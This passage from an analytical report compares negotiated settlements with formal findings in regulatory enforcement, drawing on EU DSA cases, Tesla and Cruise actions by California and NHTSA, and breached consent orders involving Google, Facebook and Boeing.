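| TikTok Lite | Commitments | 22 April 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 3.5 | Suspended on 24 April 2024 |
| AliExpress: recommendations, advertising and sellers | Commitments | 14 March 2024 | June 2025 | 15 | Commitments binding from June 2025 |
| TikTok: advertising repository | Commitments | 19 February 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 21.5 | After the decision |
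| Meta: reporting and complaints | Commitments | 30 April 2024 | 30 November 2026 | 31 | By the end of March 2027 |
| Temu | Finding | 31 October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 | After a plan due on 28 August 2026 |
| X | Finding | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 23.5 | Label by late May 2026; the rest by mid-January 2027 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | Finding | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 | After a plan due on 20 October 2026 |

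Commitments took from 3.5 to 31 months and findings from 19 to 28, so settling was often faster, but not always. Part of the difference comes from how early the company made an acceptable offer. Measured from the Commission's preliminary findings, Meta's settlement and the finding against AliExpress each took about 13 months, the finding against Temu about ten, and the one against X about 17.

Commitments have a clearer time advantage after the case closes. Meta has four months to change its service because it and the Commission have already agreed on the changes. X has more than 13 months from the finding to fix its advertising repository and open its data to researchers, because it and the Commission had to settle the details first. Meta's changes are due about 17 months after the preliminary findings in its case, and X's after 30.

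Seven outcomes are too few to establish a general pattern, and some companies had harder changes to make than others. As in the Amazon case, the decision date is a poor measure of how quickly the problem was fixed. TikTok Lite's rewards were gone long before that case closed, while X's advertising repository could remain inadequate for more than a year after its case closed.

### What a commitment leaves undecided

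Critics of commitments accept that they can be faster but object that they leave the law unclear. In March 2015, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, warned in the *Financial Times* against settling cases routinely and said that only court rulings could develop the law, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog.

The X case shows that a finding can help clarify a new law. X argued that the rules were unclear and that the Commission had given too little guidance. The Commission answered that companies already had to follow the DSA as written. It also decided that the "provider" of X included Musk as well as three companies, which could affect how it fines other platforms with a controlling owner. If X had settled, the Commission would not have had to rule on either point. X has appealed, so the courts will have the opportunity to consider the Commission's answers and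 could reject them.

The AliExpress finding is of more practical use to other companies. Marketplaces can learn from it that they must compare the number of moderators with their workload, and that counting removed listings is not enough if sellers can relist the same products. Competitors can also copy the terms of a commitment, but they cannot tell which terms the law requires and which the company offered just to end the case. The same problem could arise under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission accept commitments from developers of general-purpose AI models.

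A commitment decision also leaves victims with more to prove if they sue for damages. National courts cannot contradict a Commission decision that finds a competition infringement, so a customer who sues after one has to prove only that the infringement caused a loss and how large the loss was. After a commitment decision, the customer must also prove the infringement, usually without the Commission's access to the company's internal documents. The European Court of Auditors suggested that fear of private claims might help explain why fewer cartel members were reporting themselves to the Commission.

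The Commission defends commitments on the grounds that they can restore competition sooner and free its staff for other cases. Commitments also do not prevent a national court from finding an infringement, as the EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 in a dispute between the Spanish petrol station operator Gasorba and the oil company Repsol. The court added that national courts must take the Commission's preliminary assessment into account and treat it as an indication, or even initial evidence, that the agreement was anticompetitive. This helps victims, but much less than a finding that national courts must follow.

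Since 2018 the Commission has also offered lower fines in non-cartel competition cases to companies that admit the infringement and cooperate closely, much as it has for cartel members since 2008. It still issues a formal finding, so other companies learn how it interprets the law and victims can rely on the decision in court. Companies have less reason to agree to this than to a commitment decision, because they have to accept liability and usually pay a fine.

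## Automated driving: findings, recalls and consent orders

US regulators have used both a formal violation finding and a negotiated settlement to address problems with Tesla's driver-assistance system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, proved that Tesla had marketed the system under a misleading name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, negotiated a recall of the software over how the system worked.

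Tesla sold the system in two versions. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, and Full Self-Driving also handles turns and city streets. Both require the driver to watch the road the whole time.

### California's case against Tesla

The DMV served its charges against Tesla on 28 July 2022, according to a declaration accompanying the charging document, California DMV's *Accusation* (2022). The department's recent press releases give the date as November 2023. That filing was an amended version, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. Counting from the later date would understate the case's length by 16 months.

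| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | DMV opens its investigation |
| 28 July 2022 | DMV serves the accusation |
| November 2023 | DMV files an amended accusation |
| Between then and the judge's decision | Tesla replaces "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" |
| 10 June 2024 | Judge refuses to dismiss the case |
| 21–25 July 2025 | Five-day hearing |
| 20 November 2025 | Judge issues a proposed decision |
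| 16 December 2025 | DMV adopts the findings, reduces the penalty and gives Tesla 60 days |
| January 2026 | Tesla discontinues Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada |
| 13 February 2026 | Date of Tesla's court complaint against the DMV |
| 14 February 2026 | The 60 days end |
| 17 February 2026 | DMV announces that Tesla has complied |

The accusation concerned Tesla's website on five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. Besides the two product names, the DMV objected to a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla also told owners that if they said nothing, the car would check their calendar and take them to their next appointment. Tesla's disclaimers stated that drivers had to supervise the car, but the DMV argued that a disclaimer that contradicts the main claim is itself misleading and does not cure the violation.

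Tesla replied in December 2023 that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had never objected, so the company had relied on its "implicit approval". It also claimed a constitutional right to use them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). In June 2024, administrative law judge Juliet Cox let the case proceed, ruling that the accusations would support enforcement if the DMV could prove them, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla must face California's false marketing claims concerning Autopilot* (2024).

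According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge eventually found the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. It had also argued that its claim about trips without driver action described a future goal, but the judge pointed out that Tesla had written the claim in the present tense. The judge found that "Autopilot" was not plainly false, but was ambiguous in a way that could lead a reasonable buyer to think the car did not need constant attention.

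The judge rejected restitution for customers because the case had not established a measurable financial loss. She proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to believe the company would otherwise stop misleading the public.

The California DMV kept the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla had not dealt with its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Several news outlets, including Transport Topics, reported the deadline as 90 days. The threat was still serious because Tesla registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month.

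Most of the delay came before the hearing, which began almost three years after the DMV served the accusation and lasted five days. The Los Angeles Times reported that the DMV spent about a year on further research before it asked for a hearing date. Tesla's attempt to have the case dismissed took up part of the remaining time. After the hearing, the judge took four months to write her decision, the DMV took less than four weeks to review it, and Tesla took about two months to comply.

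During those years, the public learned little about how strong the evidence was. Even the judge's decision stayed confidential until the DMV acted on it, according to *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* (Mui and Nieves, 2025). The public then had a reasoned ruling on each name and on Tesla's defences.

### Which changes the finding explains

According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla changed the wording of "Full Self-Driving" before any violation finding but stopped using "Autopilot" only after one was made.

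The finding is the most likely reason Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had used the name since 2014 and kept it for more than three years after the DMV first charged it, then dropped it within two months of a ruling that carried a deadline and a penalty. But Tesla also had commercial reasons for the change. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) reports that at about the same time, Tesla stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Dropping the simpler product may have encouraged drivers to subscribe. Tesla also dropped Autopilot in the rest of the US and in Canada, where the DMV has no authority, perhaps because it wanted the same marketing across the region or because the decision was mainly about revenue.

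The reasons for the earlier change are harder to identify. Tesla made it while the charges were pending, but California's legislature had also passed a law against exaggerating what automated cars can do, and customers who had paid up to $15,000 for the feature were suing. The change was also smaller, since Tesla kept the phrase that the judge later called false and added "(Supervised)" after it. The judge wrote that requiring Tesla to clarify its marketing further would not be a burden, but the DMV accepted the new name.

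Tesla then sued to remove the finding, even though it had already done what the DMV asked. It wants the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate an order that "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser, according to Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla says the DMV never proved that anyone was actually confused, and had earlier pointed out that no customer came forward in the case. Electrek reports that a survey by Tesla's own expert found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers. The court appears not to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026.

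The lawsuit fits the prediction that a finding harms a company more than the remedy does. Tesla no longer needed to avoid a suspension, but the finding could still affect its reputation and the lawsuits that customers and crash victims had brought over the same system.

One of those crash cases also shows how a loss at trial can lead to settlements. Tesla turned down a $60 million offer to settle a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered it to pay $243 million, and a federal judge upheld the verdict the following February. Between the verdict and that ruling, Tesla settled at least four other crash lawsuits for undisclosed sums, according to Electrek. This fits the bargaining model, in which a defendant becomes more willing to settle when a verdict raises its estimate of what it could lose.

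The DMV's finding may be less useful to ordinary buyers. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California bring class actions over self-driving (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). A customer who has to sue alone over a few thousand dollars may not find it worthwhile, even with the finding to cite.

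### How a federal recall is negotiated

US car makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve a driver-assistance system before it goes on sale. The agency's investigators look for defects afterwards by reviewing complaints and crash reports. If they see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation, which they upgrade to an engineering analysis if the evidence supports the concern.

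The company can end the process at any point by filing a recall. Federal law requires it to report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. The company describes the defect and proposes the remedy, usually after discussing both with NHTSA's staff, and can state in the filing that it disagrees with the agency. It must then notify owners, fix the problem free of charge and send NHTSA regular progress reports, or risk civil penalties. A "voluntary" car recall is therefore much more binding than the voluntary plans CPSC negotiates for household goods.

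NHTSA can also order a recall. It issues an initial decision that a defect exists, holds a public meeting at which the company can respond, and then makes a final decision. If the company still refuses, the government has to sue and prove the defect to a court, which considers the evidence afresh instead of deferring to the agency.

The government can lose when it tries to force a recall. In 1983 the Justice Department sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million of its 1980 X-cars, whose rear brakes allegedly locked and caused skids. A federal judge ruled for the company in 1987, and an appeals court agreed the next year. In September 2023, after the manufacturer ARC Automotive refused to recall about 52 million airbag inflators, NHTSA issued an initial decision that they were defective. More than a year later, the agency still had not made that decision final.

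Because an order can take years of litigation and still fail in court, NHTSA usually negotiates, and formal defect decisions are very rare.

A case can also end without a recall. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners move their parked cars by phone, after reports that cars had hit garage doors, gates and other parked cars. Tesla released several software updates to improve how the cars detected obstacles. In April 2026 the agency closed the investigation, which covered about 2.59 million vehicles, because the incidents were rare and minor and nobody had reported an injury. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Tesla therefore changed the software during the investigation without an official decision on whether the original version was defective.

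### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas crashed into stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. The central question was whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive, since a driver who trusts it too much may not react when it fails.

From October 2023, Tesla and NHTSA met several times to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions and possible software changes. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States. Tesla stated in the filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. NHTSA therefore never made a formal defect decision, although press reports often say it "determined" that Autopilot was unsafe.

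Tesla delivered the remedy over the internet and began to send it out almost immediately. The update:

- made the visual warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent
- made it simpler to switch the steering feature on and off
- added checks when drivers used the feature away from the motorways it was designed for
- suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention

NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and published its analysis of 956 reported crashes. It excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or Autopilot not being in use. Of the remaining 467, at least 13 were fatal and involved apparent driver misuse of the system. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it thought the name suggested that the driver was not in control and encouraged too much trust. The negotiated recall therefore led to a fairly detailed public account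 of the danger, but the account came four months after the remedy and without a legal finding.

On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's first tests of them had raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. These were reasons to investigate, but NHTSA had not concluded that the recall had failed. Transport Topics reported that the inquiry was still open in December 2025, two years after Tesla filed the recall.

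| | California DMV | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Misleading names and claims | Weak safeguards against inattentive driving |
| Investigation opened | May 2021 | August 2021 |
| Legal outcome | Formal determination, 16 December 2025 | Negotiated recall, 12 December 2023 |
| Time to outcome | 55 months | 28 months |
| Main change | "Autopilot" dropped by February 2026 | Software update from December 2023 |
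| Check on the remedy | Compliance announced two months after the decision | Inquiry still open two years after the recall |

The recall took about half as long as the finding and dealt with the more direct danger. But neither regulator corrected the whole problem. The recall did not change the name, even though NHTSA thought the name contributed to the problem, and the DMV's order did not change the software. The federal route produced a first change sooner but was slower on verification.

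NHTSA has continued to investigate Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas after linking the system to 58 incidents, some of which involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes, according to Electrek. In March 2026 it upgraded a Full Self-Driving investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The agency still had doubts about how the cars drive after the 2023 recall and the addition of "(Supervised)" to the system's name.

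### Four responses to the Cruise crash

California's DMV moved far faster against Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The same day, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, suspended the permit it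 had issued to Cruise.

Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In early November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. All of this happened before any hearing, finding or settlement.

The DMV could impose the interim suspension because companies need a permit to run driverless cars in California. Tesla's system legally counts as driver assistance, so Tesla needed no such permit. The DMV had to act against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars instead, which meant proving its case to a judge first. This difference in powers probably explains more of the gap between 22 days and four and a half years than any difference in how hard the two companies resisted.

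Three settlements followed.

| Date | Authority | Form | Payment | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension | None | No driverless operation in California |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement | $112,500 | More reports on collisions and stalled cars |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order | $1.5 million | A corrective action plan, and reports on the fleet, its mileage and traffic citations for at least two years |
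| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 | A safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years |

All three concerned what Cruise had told the authorities, and none decided whether its cars drove safely enough. The utilities commission pursued Cruise for withholding information about the crash. Cruise first offered $75,000 and ended up paying $112,500. NHTSA's consent order dealt with crash reports that left out the dragging. Federal rules require companies to report serious crashes of automated vehicles quickly. NHTSA relies on those reports to find defects, so an incomplete report can mean it finds them later.

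The clearest admission came in Cruise's agreement with prosecutors, in which the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The settlement spared Cruise a conviction, but it gave the public a plainer acknowledgement of fault than has the formal case against Tesla, which still disputes the DMV's finding.

The payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not run its service without them in California, where it had started. It never resumed driverless rides there. On 10 December 2024, less than a month after the last settlement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

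As a result, the settlements provide almost no evidence about compliance. They required Cruise to report for years on a driverless service that it was about to abandon. Cruise may not have broken its promises, but it had little opportunity to conceal crash information once it stopped running driverless taxis.

### What came first

In these cases the product usually changed before the formal outcome. Tesla reworded "Full Self-Driving" after the charges but before the finding. It updated its parking feature while NHTSA was investigating, and released the Autopilot update as it filed the recall, without waiting for a formal decision. An interim measure took Cruise's cars off the road months before the company reached any settlement. The only exception was the name "Autopilot", which stayed in use throughout the case and was dropped after the finding.

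Charges and threats may prompt most changes, and findings may matter only for the changes a company resists most, but five changes are too few to establish this. Even if companies made only half of their changes before a formal outcome, a random set of five would include at least four early changes about 19 percent of the time.

The five cases are also far from a random sample. Four involve Tesla, so they may reflect the habits of one company and its chief executive, Elon Musk. All five became well known because the product was new or someone was badly hurt, and a less publicized case against a small parts maker might have gone differently. Tesla also faced the DMV, NHTSA, a new state law and private lawsuits in the same years, so the order of events is weak evidence of cause.

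The kind of correction also matters. Tesla could drop a name by editing its website and sales material, and the DMV could check the result by reading them. DMV director Steve Gordon told reporters that Tesla had already branded its cars properly in other markets. Nine weeks after the finding, *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the department was satisfied.

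A control system is much harder to correct. Engineers have to work out how drivers will respond to new warnings, avoid annoying them into looking for ways around the system, and make sure the change causes no new errors. Sending the software to 2 million cars may take only days, but a regulator then needs tests and months of crash data to learn whether people are safer. If NHTSA had obtained a formal order in 2023 instead of a negotiated recall, it would still have had to wait for the same data.

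## Negotiated orders that companies later broke

Cruise shut down its robotaxi business before anyone could learn whether it would keep its promises. Google, Facebook and Boeing kept operating for years after their settlements, and US authorities later accused all three of breaking them. Each time, the authorities could enforce a signed agreement instead of starting a new case from nothing.

### Google and the Safari browser

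Google's first case concerned Buzz, a social network it added to Gmail. According to the FTC (2012), Google had told Gmail users that it would use their information only to provide email, and then broke that promise. Google settled, and the consent order took effect in October 2011. The company promised not to misrepresent how much control people had over the collection of their information. It also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme, apparently the first the FTC had required, and have outside auditors check it regularly for 20 years.

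The breach involved cookies, small files that advertisers use to recognise a browser and follow it from site to site. Apple's Safari browser blocked most advertising cookies, and Google had told Safari users that this would keep out its own tracking cookie. But Google placed a temporary cookie that, as the FTC put it, "opened the door" to all cookies from Google's advertising domain. The order was four months old in February 2012, when a Stanford researcher, Jonathan Mayer, uncovered the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google hit with record $22.5-million fine for Safari tracking* (2012).

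By August, Google had agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, at the time the FTC's largest civil penalty against a single company. A federal court approved the settlement on 16 November 2012, nine months after Mayer's discovery.

According to Next TV's *Google Settles FTC Safari Complaint With Record Civil Penalty*, Google replied that the FTC's case rested on a 2009 help page, written two years before the order and a year before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. If that is right, Google broke the order by leaving an old statement uncorrected. The order covered the statement because Safari users could still read it. Google might have caught the problem if it had reviewed all its existing statements to users when the order began.

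### Facebook and outside apps

Facebook's 2012 consent order settled allegations that it had misled people about how much of their data it shared with outside apps and how much control they had over that sharing. Facebook promised not to misrepresent these practices and to run a reasonable privacy programme. An outside assessor had to report on the programme every two years.

The breach took more than five years to become public. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an outside app. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, had found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Tom's Guide's *Facebook Slammed with $5 Billion Fine for Privacy Fails* reports that the FTC investigated for 16 months. The agency announced a second settlement in July 2019.

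Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the three commissioners who voted for the settlement, defended it and set out the allegations in *In re Facebook, Inc*. The FTC alleged that Facebook had again misled users about data sharing and had let its own financial interests affect how it enforced its rules against app developers. The agency also alleged new deceptions, including about phone numbers that people had provided for security. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue and 23 percent of its profit.

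The new order also changed who watches the company:

- The assessor has to rely mainly on its own fact-gathering and tests, and the FTC can approve or remove it.
- A board committee of independent directors meets the assessor every quarter without Facebook's managers present.
- Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive and controlling shareholder, has to certify compliance every quarter and is personally liable for a false certificate.
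- Facebook has to report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it.

In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking this order too, this time citing gaps that the assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation.

### Boeing's three agreements

In December 2015 Boeing settled 13 cases with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and oversees their manufacture. Most involved apparent failures to correct earlier problems, according to the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015). Boeing paid $12 million and promised to improve its safety management, internal audits and factory records. It had to send the FAA its audit results every quarter and faced up to $24 million in further penalties over five years if it fell short, according to World Airline News' *Boeing's statement on U.S. Federal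 Aviation Administration settlement* (2015). The FAA wrote that it would not have accepted these sums without the promised reforms, so Boeing got the kind of advance credit that Jennings warns about.

Boeing deceived the FAA while this agreement was in force. It had designed the 737 Max so that pilots of the previous model would need only a few hours of computer-based training, which was much cheaper for airlines than simulator sessions. In November 2016, two Boeing employees learned that MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down, could switch on at far lower speeds than the company had told the FAA's training specialists. They concealed this from the specialists. Two 737 Max aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's audits for the FAA mainly covered engineering and factory processes, and were unlikely to reveal that two employees were withholding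 information about pilot training.

In February 2021, the FAA announced that it had collected $5.4 million of the possible $24 million because Boeing had missed some of its targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority (FAA, 2021). Boeing could not appeal, but the five-year term had already ended. The company paid another $1.21 million to settle two newer cases. Both included allegations that it had put undue pressure on employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, although it had promised in 2015 to protect their unit from interference.

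A month earlier, the Justice Department had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS and, on the same day, signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. It also promised a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Prosecutors did not require an outside monitor, and Boeing reported on its own progress.

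| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2021 | Deferred prosecution agreement begins, with a three-year term |
| 5 January 2024 | A panel blows out of a 737 Max in mid-air |
| 14 May 2024 | Justice Department declares that Boeing broke the agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| 5 December 2024 | Judge rejects the plea agreement |
| 29 May 2025 | Prosecutors and Boeing sign a non-prosecution agreement |
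| 6 November 2025 | Judge dismisses the charge |
| 31 March 2026 | Appeals court refuses to reopen the case |

The panel blew out two days before the agreement's term was due to end. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the accident showed Boeing had not kept its promises. MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution* (2024) notes that prosecutors did not mention the blowout in their breach letter.

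They gave their reasons a year later, in an attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing had improved its compliance programme but had not extended it far enough into its factories. Workers often did assembly steps out of order, which makes defects more likely, and did not always record the removal of parts. Some stamped unfinished work as complete. Boeing uses these records to certify each aircraft as airworthy, so false or missing entries can lead it to give the FAA a false certificate.

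Much of this evidence had existed for years. Boeing's risk assessments from 2021 to 2023 had identified the danger of out-of-order work, and the company had received hundreds of internal reports about stamping. The FAA had been taking action over removed parts since 2019. In April 2024 Boeing told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina. Stamping was one of the problems Boeing had promised in 2015 to address, with compulsory training by July 2016 and refreshers every two years. Yet the workers responsible for the false stamps did not understand the policy, and Boeing had not trained them effectively.

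### How the criminal case ended

The 2024 plea agreement would have given Boeing a criminal conviction and an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. After Donald Trump took office, the Justice Department stopped insisting on a guilty plea, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

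The 2025 agreement was worth about $1.1 billion: a further fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families and at least $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes, including anything Boeing had spent on them since July 2024. Boeing again admitted that its conduct was a crime and promised not to contradict this in public. It could hire a compliance consultant of its choice instead of having a monitor.

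Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in an acquittal. Judge O'Connor called this concern "unserious" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because Boeing had already signed a confession. He also thought the agreement did too little to protect passengers. But he could not refuse to dismiss the case just because he disagreed with the prosecutors about the public interest.

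Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the agreement, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), but others tried to have it set aside. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

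### Who found the breaches

| Settlement | Main monitoring | Time until the breach came to light | Who or what exposed it | Second sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 | Regular outside audits | 4 months | A university researcher | $22.5 million |
| Facebook, 2012 | Outside assessor every two years | More than 5 years | Journalists | $5 billion and a stricter order |
| Boeing and the FAA, 2015 | Boeing's own audits, sent to the FAA | About 5 years | The FAA's assessment against agreed targets | $5.4 million |
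| Boeing and the Justice Department, 2021 | Boeing's own reports | 40 months to the breach finding | Prosecutors' review, after a mid-air accident | A $1.1 billion agreement without a conviction |

Outside assessors exposed none of these four breaches, partly because they checked too rarely. If an assessor reports every two years, a breach that starts at a random moment will last a year on average before the next report. If the assessor also misses half the breaches each time, the average time to detection rises to three years. With quarterly checks and the same success rate, it would be about four and a half months.

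Assessors also depend on what the company shows them. Mayer could study Google's cookies from outside because they were on ordinary users' computers, but nobody outside Boeing could see whether a mechanic had recorded the removal of a part. Independent monitoring matters more when outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping its promises, yet Boeing had no independent monitor under either agreement.

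Access to information is not enough if nobody acts on it. Boeing's compliance department was not involved in the assessments that identified out-of-order work as a danger, so it never considered whether the problem could also lead to false statements to the FAA. Facebook's 2019 order is meant to prevent such gaps by sending the same information to several people, but the majority commissioners conceded that the order could not rule out further "privacy missteps".

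### Did the first settlement fail?

The companies had promised to prevent much of what they later did. According to the FTC, Facebook again misled people about data sharing, and Boeing still had false stamps in its records eight years after promising to deal with them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed another fine against Boeing, of $3.1 million, partly for interfering with safety officials' independence. Critics doubted that the second round of sanctions would work any better. Consumer Reports (2019) thought Facebook's $5 billion settlement was not enough to make a real difference. Commissioner Thomas Rosch voted against Google's penalty because it was tiny compared with the company's revenue and because the settlement let Google deny that it had broken the order.

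Defenders reply that the first settlements made the second penalties possible. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an order. Google agreed to its penalty less than a year after its order took effect. Simons and his colleagues thought that no court would have fined Facebook anything close to $5 billion. The most a court had awarded the FTC in a contested consumer protection case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network, although the theoretical maximum in that case was more than $727 billion. They also doubted that a judge would have reorganised Facebook's board, since the FTC could not show that the existing structure was illegal.

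The defenders are right about the value of an order, but the FTC can also issue one, with the same penalties for a breach, if it wins a contested case. Settling gave the agency the power to seek those penalties from Google and Facebook sooner, and without the risk of losing. A single fine with no continuing order would not have given it that power.

The expected penalty for breaking an order also has to be large enough to deter companies. Facebook's order dates from the same year as Google's $22.5 million penalty. If Facebook judged the cost of a breach by what Google had paid, it had little to fear. Facebook's own 2019 penalty was more than 200 times larger and should worry other companies more, though the cases above do not show whether it has changed their behaviour.

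A second settlement also has drawbacks. In its second settlement with Facebook, the FTC gave up all claims that the company had breached its 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including over breaches it had not yet discovered. Two commissioners dissented. According to their colleagues, they thought this release was too broad, wanted tighter limits on data collection, and objected that the FTC had not investigated enough to justify leaving Zuckerberg out of the case. Because Google and Facebook both settled again, no court decided whether either had broken its order.

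Boeing's case is the hardest for defenders of negotiated settlements to explain. Prosecutors had a signed confession, and the 2021 agreement let them decide on their own whether Boeing had broken it. Despite this strong position, they dropped the charge. A settlement can make a severe second sanction easier to impose, but the enforcer must still be willing to impose it.

### Orders that end early

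A later administration can also cancel an order that nobody has broken. Rytr sells an AI writing service that, among other things, drafted customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the review feature helped people deceive consumers, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews. The commissioners approved the order on 16 December 2024 over two dissents, one of them from Andrew Ferguson, who soon became chairman.

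About a year later, the Commission cancelled the order, for reasons given in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew of customers using them to deceive. Ferguson had argued that the same theory would let the FTC go after makers of pencils and word processors. The Commission also concluded that the order burdened AI innovation. The White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review its existing orders for such burdens. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first time the agency acted on that instruction. FTC rules allowed Rytr to object to the cancellation, but it had no reason to defend an order that restricted it.

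Financial regulators have also ended settlements early. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, terminated a 2023 consent order against Toyota's US lending arm years before it was due to expire.

Agencies can undo formal findings too. The FTC can reopen any earlier order if it decides the public interest requires it, and the White House told it to review contested final orders and court injunctions as well as consent orders. CPSC threw out an administrative judge's decision when it dropped its case against Leachco. Still, Rytr's order was unusually easy to cancel because it rested only on allegations. If the FTC had proved its case at a hearing, the new commissioners would have had to explain why the evidence and findings no longer justified the order. A hearing might also have exposed a weak legal theory before the FTC issued an order.

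A conviction would probably have been harder to undo in Boeing's case. Prosecutors could ask a judge to dismiss a pending charge, but they could not have erased a conviction that way. But a company that loses a contested case can appeal, as X has done, while one that signs a consent order usually gives up that right. A finding that survives appeal is probably more durable than a settlement, though these cases are too few to confirm it.

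### Famous breaches are not a sample

People remember the orders against Google, Facebook and Boeing because the breaches became news. If 200 companies were under similar orders, newspapers would report the largest and most harmful breaches whether ten companies or a hundred broke their promises, so the best-known cases would look much the same. GAO counted 101 FTC enforcement actions over internet privacy in the ten years to mid-2018, nearly all of which ended in settlements. The Google and Facebook breaches are weak evidence of how the other companies behaved.

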